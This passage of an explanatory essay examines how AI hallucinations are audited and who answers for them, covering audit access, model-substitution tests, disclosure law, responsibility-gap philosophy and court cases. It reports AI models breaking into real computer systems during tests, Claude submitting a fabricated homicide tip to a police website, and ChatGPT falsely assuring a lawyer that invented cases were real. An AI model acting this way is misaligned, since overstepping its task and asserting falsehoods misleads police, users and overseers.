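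An error count also misses faults that are not false statements. Li and colleagues say that data protection authorities in Britain and the EU take too narrow a view by treating accuracy as the main protection against hallucination. For example, a summary of a medical dispute can be accurate in every sentence and still give the impression that doctors agree.

### Is questioning the model enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only question a model will miss too much. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they choose the ones they expect to matter. If a model fails on one question in a million, a random sample of 300 questions has about a 0.03% chance of including one that it fails on.

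An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently by using the gradient to estimate which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a bad output. For language models, this search often finds strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

Auditors who can only question a system also can't tell which part of it produced an answer. If a chatbot declines to name a dangerous dose, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters to a deployer who plans to use the model without the filter. An auditor can't settle the matter by asking the model, because models' explanations of their own decisions often don't match the computation that produced them. And if the provider knows the test questions, it can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying weakness.

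Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only collect examples in which it does or doesn't. With access to the weights, the auditor can train a probe to tell from the model's hidden states whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe can, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of examples, but it isn't conclusive, because the hidden states may contain the information in a form that the probe can't read.

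Besides white-box access, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and tested a system, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Auditors who know what the company has already tested can concentrate on what it hasn't. They can also find out whether the company knew about a flaw and what it did about it, which they can't establish by questioning the model.

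Companies have resisted such access. When Google lobbied the EU on the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for testing inputs and outputs. Such tests show how the actual system behaves in practice, while documents may describe something else, and they carry less risk of leaks. The paper treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

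The access auditors need depends on what they want to find out. They can estimate how often a model gives false answers to ordinary questions by checking a random sample of its answers, and seeing the weights would add little. Auditors need deeper access to look for rare failures, to explain errors and to judge whether the developer took reasonable care.

The more serious objection is that audits could leak trade secrets, or even the weights, which criminals could then use without any safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose three protections:

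- **Remote access.** Auditors run their analyses on the provider's servers and receive only the results. Some results would let them reconstruct the weights, so a procedure is needed for disputes over particular requests.
- **Secure rooms.** Auditors work at the company's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in this way, with more than 300 inspectors.
- **Legal duties.** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and avoid conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

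They admit that companies may find it harder to enforce these rules on auditors than on their own staff. But employees, whom competitors regularly hire away, know at least as much as auditors would, so auditors need not add much to the risk of leaks that companies already accept.

### Is the advertised model the one that answers?

An audit is of little use if the provider then runs a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, deliberately or by mistake, substitute a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion. A good test for such swaps must raise few false alarms, miss few swaps, and still work if the provider tries to evade it.

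In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, and tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A service may have compressed the weights to save memory or used different settings, so a difference does not prove fraud.

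A service that swaps the model for only some requests is harder to catch. If it does so for 10% of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and all of them may look normal. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that uses the probabilities the advertised model gives to the answers. A legitimate change, such as a higher temperature or a hidden instruction, makes the whole batch of answers more or less probable under the advertised model, while a substitute produces some answers that remain improbable at any assumed temperature. Earlier tests could not detect a 10% swap from 200 requests once they allowed for the same legitimate changes.

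The few hundred short requests these tests require cost little, but the tests also need a trusted copy of the advertised model. Anyone can download Llama, but only the provider has a copy of a closed model. Outsiders can compare a closed service's answers with those it gave last month, which may show that something has changed but not which model is now running.

Cryptography can let a provider prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this. The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties it to one set of weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it, and the user's computer checks the proof.

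Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. The main obstacle is the amount of computing the provider has to do, which is about 72 times as much as for an ordinary answer, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

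Proving every answer is therefore too expensive for a popular chatbot, but a provider could prove a random selection. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to its computing costs. If the provider secretly used another model for 10% of requests and could not predict which answers it would have to prove, 29 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing the swap.

The software also needs checking, because Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A valid proof from the protocol shows only that the committed model wrote the answer. It becomes useful evidence about errors if an auditor has tested that same model, because users then know the audit applies to the answers they receive.

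### What providers disclose

Without an audit, users depend on what the provider chooses to publish. Leading companies usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing how they tested the model and what they found. System cards often include results from hallucination tests, such as the net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. But the company chooses which tests to run and how to present the results, and outsiders may not be able to repeat the tests under the same conditions. System cards also contain little information about which texts the model learned from.

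The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' disclosures on 100 questions. In the 2025 edition, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release. Because the index only measures disclosure, a company can score high even if its model makes many errors.

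The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets, the types of other sources and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

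Someone harmed by a false statement could find out from this summary that a certain website was a major source, but not whether the model learned from the page that contained the falsehood. The summary can't replace a search of the training text, like the one OLMoTrace performs.

### Powers to compel access

Regulators can demand information that companies don't publish. The AI Act gives the European Commission extensive powers over general-purpose models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and tell businesses that build on the models what they can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

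The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request the source code and access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider for refusing access.

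Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have this level of access, but the Commission is unlikely to use it to investigate a false answer given to one person. The Act sets no maximum error rate for general-purpose models. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so users may never learn what its experts found.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, keep automatic records and make human oversight possible. National authorities can inspect the training data, and can demand the source code if other checks aren't enough. These rules usually don't protect someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a rash, because the chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

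The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, so a rejected job applicant can't rely on them before that date. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, they apply from 2 August 2028.

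The United States has no comparable federal law on AI models, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

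The FTC can use such demands to obtain internal test results and emails and compare them with a company's advertising. Texas used a similar state law against Pieces. This approach works well if a company has published a specific, false error rate, but less well if it has promised nothing and merely warns users that its chatbot can make mistakes.

### When unpublished evidence changes the verdict

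Some companies voluntarily give outside evaluators access. The best-documented recent example concerns catastrophic risk, not hallucination, but it shows how much a judgement can depend on unpublished evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version.

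Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

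Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report, so they could not check what that report left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

In November, METR published two assessments based on much wider access. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true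 figure was higher. The two versions are consistent, but the public one sounds more certain.

The public still can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected important evidence. That right is valuable because it helps readers distinguish conclusions they can partly check from those they have to take on trust. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could report that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except those it noted.

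Preparing for an outside review can also expose a company's own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It found three. In August, while collecting records for a review by METR, Anthropic discovered a batch of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

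Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" such risks is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure them and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. False answers are easier to audit, because once an auditor and a provider agree on the questions and on what counts as an error, another auditor can repeat the test and should get a similar result.

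### Reporting individual flaws

Audits happen occasionally, while millions of people use these models every day and some notice errors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. Reporters would use a standard form that covers the system's version, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Providers would run disclosure programmes for a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who investigate in good faith. A shared body would pass reports on to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often also appears in other companies' models and in products built on them.

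Bug bounty programmes suit hallucinations less well than security flaws. When OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, it paid for reports of security flaws but not for reports about the content of its models' answers, including hallucinations. A single false answer may be due to chance. A report that a model gave the wrong dose of a medicine in 14 of 20 new conversations is far more useful, because it describes a repeatable error that the provider can measure before and after a change.

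Such reports can't replace a random sample, because people report only the errors they notice. If users recognise nine in ten invented restaurant addresses but only one in ten invented court cases, a provider that counts complaints will underestimate errors in legal answers much more than errors in restaurant addresses. Reports are better for finding problems that an auditor would not have thought to test for. They also create a dated record that the provider knew about a flaw.

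## Who ought to answer for an error that the user could not see coming?

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. They don't usually blame a driver who loses control of the car because of a sudden stroke, or a host who serves nuts to a guest without any hint that the guest is allergic. Someone who acts on a chatbot's false answer often has a similar excuse, since they couldn't influence how the model worked or see that the answer was wrong. The provider can plead ignorance too, because it didn't know that its model would give this answer to this person.

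### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would often leave nobody to blame. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer describes how it will behave, and people who then use it accept responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that worked normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame because the candle didn't behave as it was supposed to.

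The manufacturer of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing a missed meeting that costs a lot of money. The manufacturer chose a suitable algorithm, but the lift has since changed its own settings, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for this failure. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, a class of harms for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

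This argument applies only partly to chatbots. A model's weights normally stay the same while it answers questions, so a provider can test the version it is about to release, whereas the maker of the lift can't test settings that don't exist yet. But Matthias also relied on the opacity of neural networks, and chatbots are opaque too.

Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers responsibility to the user because it describes what to expect, which gives the user control. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes gives the user little control, so by his reasoning it can't transfer much responsibility from the provider to the user.

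### Several gaps, or none?

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Nobody could predict or prevent a car crash involving an automated driving system |
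| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't explain to a patient how she reached a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their actions to citizens | An agency relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't easily examine |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm beforehand | Engineers or managers consider only the technical benefits |

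A measure that closes one gap can leave the others open. If a hospital's insurer compensates a patient for a wrong diagnosis, the patient still has no explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough.

They also deny that machine learning created the gap in culpability. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and nobody contributed enough to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A chatbot's answer can involve at least as many people. Besides providers and deployers, Chaturvedi and colleagues count the integrators who build search tools and instructions around a model, and the people who oversee its use. The history of large organisations weakens Matthias's dilemma, because societies were able to keep such organisations without excusing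 them, by making the organisation itself answer for what its members did together.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. In his view, our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology, and blame is only one of them. We can also demand an explanation or try to correct the behaviour. His account accurately describes what people do after an accident, but correcting a model does not compensate a customer who has already lost money.

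Peter Königs (2022) asked why a gap in blame would matter even if it existed. The usual worry is that people who can escape blame will take less care, but he found this unconvincing. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers slight support for the worry. It analysed publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar applications, and found that 69% led to no change in how the application operated. Some of these failures were too minor to require a change, so the figure is weak evidence of carelessness. In any case, the law can give companies a reason to be careful by making them pay even when they don't deserve blame, and the gap would then do much less damage.

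Another proposal is that someone should accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a military commander could agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejected this in 2022 and defended a weaker version, in which people make themselves answerable for the harm but not blameworthy, so that they owe others an explanation.

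Kiener's version suits a company that sells a chatbot, because the company can investigate an error and change the product. It suits users badly, because a promise to answer for a system means little when the person making it can't examine or change the system. A person who clicks "I agree" to terms that make users responsible for all errors has usually not considered the risk, and can't explain why the model went wrong.

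### Foreseeing a kind of error

Matthias's argument depends on what a person has to be able to foresee. A nurse who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine can't foresee that this answer will be false, but probably knows that chatbots sometimes get doses wrong. The provider can find out much more, since it can test the model on thousands of such questions.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Even if we know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, he writes, this does not rule out errors.

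We don't ordinarily require that someone knew harm was certain, or could predict the particular harm, before we blame them. A driver who speeds past a school can't know whether a child will step into the road, but we blame the driver for taking the risk. Similarly, a provider that releases a medical chatbot knowing that 5% of its doses are wrong, and doesn't tell anyone, is to blame for releasing it in that state, even though the provider could not have predicted any single wrong dose.

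One of Matthias's own examples supports this view. In it, a system diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no specialist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks we can't justly blame them for a false alarm if they made the system's limits clear beforehand. That seems right. They escape blame because the risk was reasonable and they disclosed it. Lack of foresight can't be the reason, since they expected false alarms and planned for them.

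A responsibility gap remains, though it is smaller than the one Matthias described. Even if the provider, the deployer and the user all take reasonable care, some errors will get through. Nobody deserves blame for those errors, but the loss still has to fall on someone. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

Knowing that errors occur helps only if the knowledge is specific enough to act on. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating human judgement as a finite resource. A doctor who knows that a chatbot often gets children's doses wrong can focus most of their attention on those doses, while one who knows only that "AI makes mistakes" has to check every sentence with equal care and will tire.

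### Culpable ignorance

People who are to blame for their ignorance cannot use it as an excuse. Holly Smith analysed such cases in 1983, using the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know of the danger, but would have known if he had read a medical journal, as he should have. Smith calls the earlier failure to learn the "benighting act" and distinguishes it from the harmful act that the doctor later performs in ignorance.

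A user is to blame for not knowing the truth if they had reason to look for it and could have found it with reasonable effort. A lawyer who cites a court case that an AI system invented had a professional duty to read the case, and would have discovered within a minute that it didn't exist. The secrecy of the model's weights doesn't excuse the lawyer, who could have found the error without knowing why the model made it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash has less reason to be suspicious and fewer ways to check.

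Providers can also be to blame for their ignorance. A company that never measures how often its model gets doses wrong can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know the rate. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that we can't require an organisation to correct an individual output that it has no means of recognising as false, but the organisation may still be to blame for using a system whose errors it couldn't recognise.

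Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that culpable ignorance is much rarer than we think. If the doctor didn't realise that it was wrong to skip the journal, then skipping it was also done in ignorance, and we have to look for an earlier fault. For Zimmerman, the doctor is to blame only if this search ends with something he did while knowing it was wrong. A user who sincerely believed that chatbots look up every fact in a database might therefore be blameless. Other philosophers reply that people can be at fault for failing to notice what a reasonable person in their place would have noticed. The dispute matters less for companies, which can employ people to find out about risks.

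*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses crimes by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It proposes that users should be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a court would not have to establish what a particular user knew or whether they intended the crime. This rule is simpler to apply, but it would also punish someone who, through no fault of their own, had never heard of the risk. It is therefore easier to defend as a way to decide who pays for the harm than who deserves punishment.

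### The moral crumple zone

Too much blame can also fall on the user. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, and so protects the technical system, despite having little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel showed only whether a valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The operators received much of the blame, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

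Companies can easily make a person answerable for errors that the person can't catch, by assigning them to "review" an AI system's work. Suppose a hospital has a doctor sign off on AI-written summaries of patients' records and allows two minutes for each, while reading a full record takes twenty. The doctor can't reliably notice in that time that a summary omits an allergy.

According to Wood and Rebera, a person in this role may be unable to prevent harm because they do not understand the system well enough, are too slow to intervene, or trust the machine too readily. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that publications on accountability often call for human oversight without specifying who should review the outputs, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule them. Unless a deployer has settled these points, it is unfair to put most of the blame on the reviewer.

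In other cases, blaming the reviewer is fair. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard can see from the video that the person has no weapon, without understanding the system. A guard who had time to look but didn't would deserve blame for what followed.

### Control, knowledge and benefit

The most obvious principle these arguments suggest is that people should answer for what they control. The provider controls how it trains the model and how readily the model abstains. The deployer decides what the model is used for, which documents it receives and whether anyone reviews its answers. The user controls the question and what they do with the answer.

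The provider of a chatbot, the clinic that offers it and the parent who uses it may each know different things about the risk of an error. The provider may know that its model gets 2% of doses wrong without knowing that a parent is asking about a three-year-old, and the parent doesn't know the error rate. The clinic may know that many of its users are parents. Each of them should be responsible for using what they know and for passing it on to others who need it.

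Another principle is that those who profit from a risk should bear the losses it causes. This doesn't clearly separate providers from users, because users benefit too, but it is most persuasive when the harm falls on an outsider. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher who has never used the chatbot, the teacher had no control, no warning and no benefit, so no principle gives a reason to leave the loss with the teacher.

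Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to other technical flaws. Misuse by users therefore explains only a small part of the problem. Deployers as well as providers can prevent harm from flaws in the model, since a deployer can decide not to use a model for questions it often gets wrong. But deployers can't rely on a filter alone. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems on these cases and found significant gaps in their protection.

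### How much care is reasonable?

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

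B < P × L

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that there is no charge for paying off a mortgage early. If this is false, the customer will lose $5,000. Checking by phone takes $5 worth of the customer's time. If 2% of such answers are false, the expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100, which is 20 times the value of that time. A customer who knew these figures would be careless not to call. The call is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%.

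This calculation assumes that the check always reveals the error. A check that catches only 3% of the errors reduces the expected loss by $3, so it isn't worth paying $5 for. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure may be a check of this kind.

But the customer doesn't know the 2% figure. We can fairly judge customers only by what they had reason to believe, and this changes the result.

| What the customer has reason to believe | Expected loss | Is a $5 check worthwhile? | Is a $50 check worthwhile? |
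|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the answers are false | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| There is a 10% chance that the rate is 2%, and otherwise it is 0.01% | $10.45 | Yes | No |
| 0.01% of the answers are false | $0.50 | No | No |

In the middle row, the customer is unsure how reliable the chatbot is. The average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.209%. This gives an expected loss of $10.45, so the $5 call is still worthwhile. Even a 5% chance that the error rate is as high as 2% would justify it. Not knowing the error rate is therefore not a good reason to skip a cheap check when a lot of money is at stake.

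Not knowing the error rate is a better excuse for failing to check when checking is expensive. Paying an adviser $50 to check is worth the money for a customer who knows that the error rate is 2%, but not for one who is unsure of the rate. If the bank has advertised that its chatbot is right 99.99% of the time, a customer who believes this can reasonably skip even a phone call to check. In both cases, a bank or provider that knew about the 2% error rate and didn't disclose it bears more responsibility, because the customer would have checked if they had known.

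It also matters who would suffer the loss. A customer who skips the call and risks their own $5,000 is imprudent at worst, but a financial adviser who skips it and passes the chatbot's answer on to a client wrongs the client by risking the client's money.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Hand's formula tests one person's precaution at a time. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi compared the precautions that different people could take, and proposed that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

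Suppose 10,000 customers ask the bank's chatbot about the charge, and each would lose $5,000 by relying on a false answer. At an error rate of 2%, 200 of them get a false answer and, if nobody checks, lose $1 million in total. If every customer calls the bank to check, the calls cost them $50,000 in total. Now suppose the bank can spend $30,000 to have the chatbot quote the relevant clause of its policy, which lowers the error rate to 0.01%. One customer would still lose $5,000, so the total would be $35,000, making the bank the cheapest avoider. If the change cost $60,000, the phone calls would be cheaper, but only if the customers knew they needed to call.

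That condition is often not met. To address this, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in a 1972 article asking who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A bank that records its chatbot's answers can estimate the error rate, whereas each customer sees only one answer.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that this approach tends to place liability for AI agents on providers. Users may not recognise a defect, and those who do may be unable to change how the agent works. But providers can object that they can't anticipate how people will use their models, and so would face risks they can't quantify. Gabison and Xian suggest that the parties divide the risk by contract, after legislators and courts have made clear who is liable without a contract.

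This works best between a provider and a large deployer, because both can estimate the risk and bargain over it. The bank could promise to use the model only for certain questions, and the provider could then price the risk. A customer who opens a chat window can't bargain, and the teacher with the invented criminal record isn't a party to any contract.

One customer in 10,000 still loses $5,000 after the bank has improved its chatbot, although nobody was careless. The bank can bear this loss more easily than the customer can, since it amounts to 50 cents for each customer who asked. The bank also profits from using a chatbot instead of staff. Both are good reasons for the bank to pay even if it is not to blame.

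### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model had to think of example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, and one of these pages had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website contained no description of a perpetrator.

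Anthropic was the provider, deployer and user, so no outside user can be blamed for failing to check. It had trained the model, set the task and decided to run the test on live websites. It also stood to benefit from the test, while the police and the victim's family gained nothing.

Anthropic probably couldn't have predicted that Claude would submit this tip on this page. But it had evidently foreseen that the model might do harm on real websites, because its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Anyone who sends a text generator to random web pages can expect it to find forms and fill them with invented text, and text that would be harmless in a test file becomes a false statement when the police receive it. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude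 was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which makes the outcome look more foreseeable.

We can't put reliable numbers into Hand's formula here, but the burden of the precautions seems small. A ban on submitting forms would have made the test less realistic, because many tasks on the web end with a form. Anthropic could instead have used copies of the pages, or had the model stop just before submitting. It has since moved some of its tests offline and built software that blocked all the cases the company disclosed, including this one. This shows such a precaution was possible, though it is easier to design one after the event.

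The harm was small because the website marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". But the L in Hand's formula is the loss a careful person would have expected beforehand. A tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time and given a grieving family false hope, and Anthropic had not set up the spam filter that prevented this.

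The police complained mainly about the delay. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and by the police's account told them on 7 October. Anthropic's ignorance became harder to excuse after 30 July, when it reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during other tests. That gave it a strong reason to search the records of every test with internet access. Gabison and Xian compare people who delegate tasks to AI agents with employers, who can be liable under American law for failing to supervise their staff. By that standard, not noticing the tip for two months after the July report was a separate failure from the missing instruction.

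The person closest to the error was presumably whoever wrote the instructions. Blaming that person alone would create a moral crumple zone, because the decisions to use live websites and to leave the results unreviewed for weeks are normally a company's to make, not one employee's.

Responsibility would have been harder to assign if another company had run the same test with Claude. That company would have chosen the live websites and written the incomplete instructions, so it should answer for those decisions and for failing to supervise the model. Anthropic would still have been better placed to know how readily Claude submits forms. It should answer for any tendency to submit them too readily that it knew about, or would have found with reasonable testing, and didn't disclose to its customers.

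## Whom have courts held responsible for false AI output?

Courts have most often penalised people, especially lawyers, who passed on false AI answers without checking them. They have also held businesses responsible for what their own chatbots told customers. AI developers have won two of the three best-known cases against them. Google lost the third, in Munich, and has said it will appeal.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

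Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. To counter this, his lawyers cited several fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were and that he could find them in the main legal databases. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated.

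In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Schwartz, one of the lawyers, said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could invent cases. That was a poor excuse by the second filing, because Avianca had already told the court that it couldn't find them. Castel indicated that he would have seen the matter differently if the lawyers had admitted the problem then. On the day he imposed the fine, he also dismissed Mata's claim because it had been filed too late.

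The leading English judgment, the Divisional Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), concerns lawyers in two cases. In one, 18 of the 45 decisions cited in the court papers did not exist. The client had found them with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on the client's research. The judges referred the solicitor to his regulator. In the other case, they thought a barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but chose not to start them and referred her to her regulator.

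Penalties vary widely. In June 2026, a Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who said this was the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). Invented testimony is harder to catch than an invented precedent because someone has to read the trial record to find it, rather than search a legal database.

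The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases that involve hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The number of cases he logged per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He logged 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, though some decisions probably reach the database late.

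Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases. But the database can only include errors that somebody noticed. A false claim about what a real case held is harder to spot than a citation to a case that doesn't exist, so the decline may partly reflect less obvious errors. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October. Many lower-court decisions are never published, so the true number is probably higher.

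### The prosecutor's invented precedent

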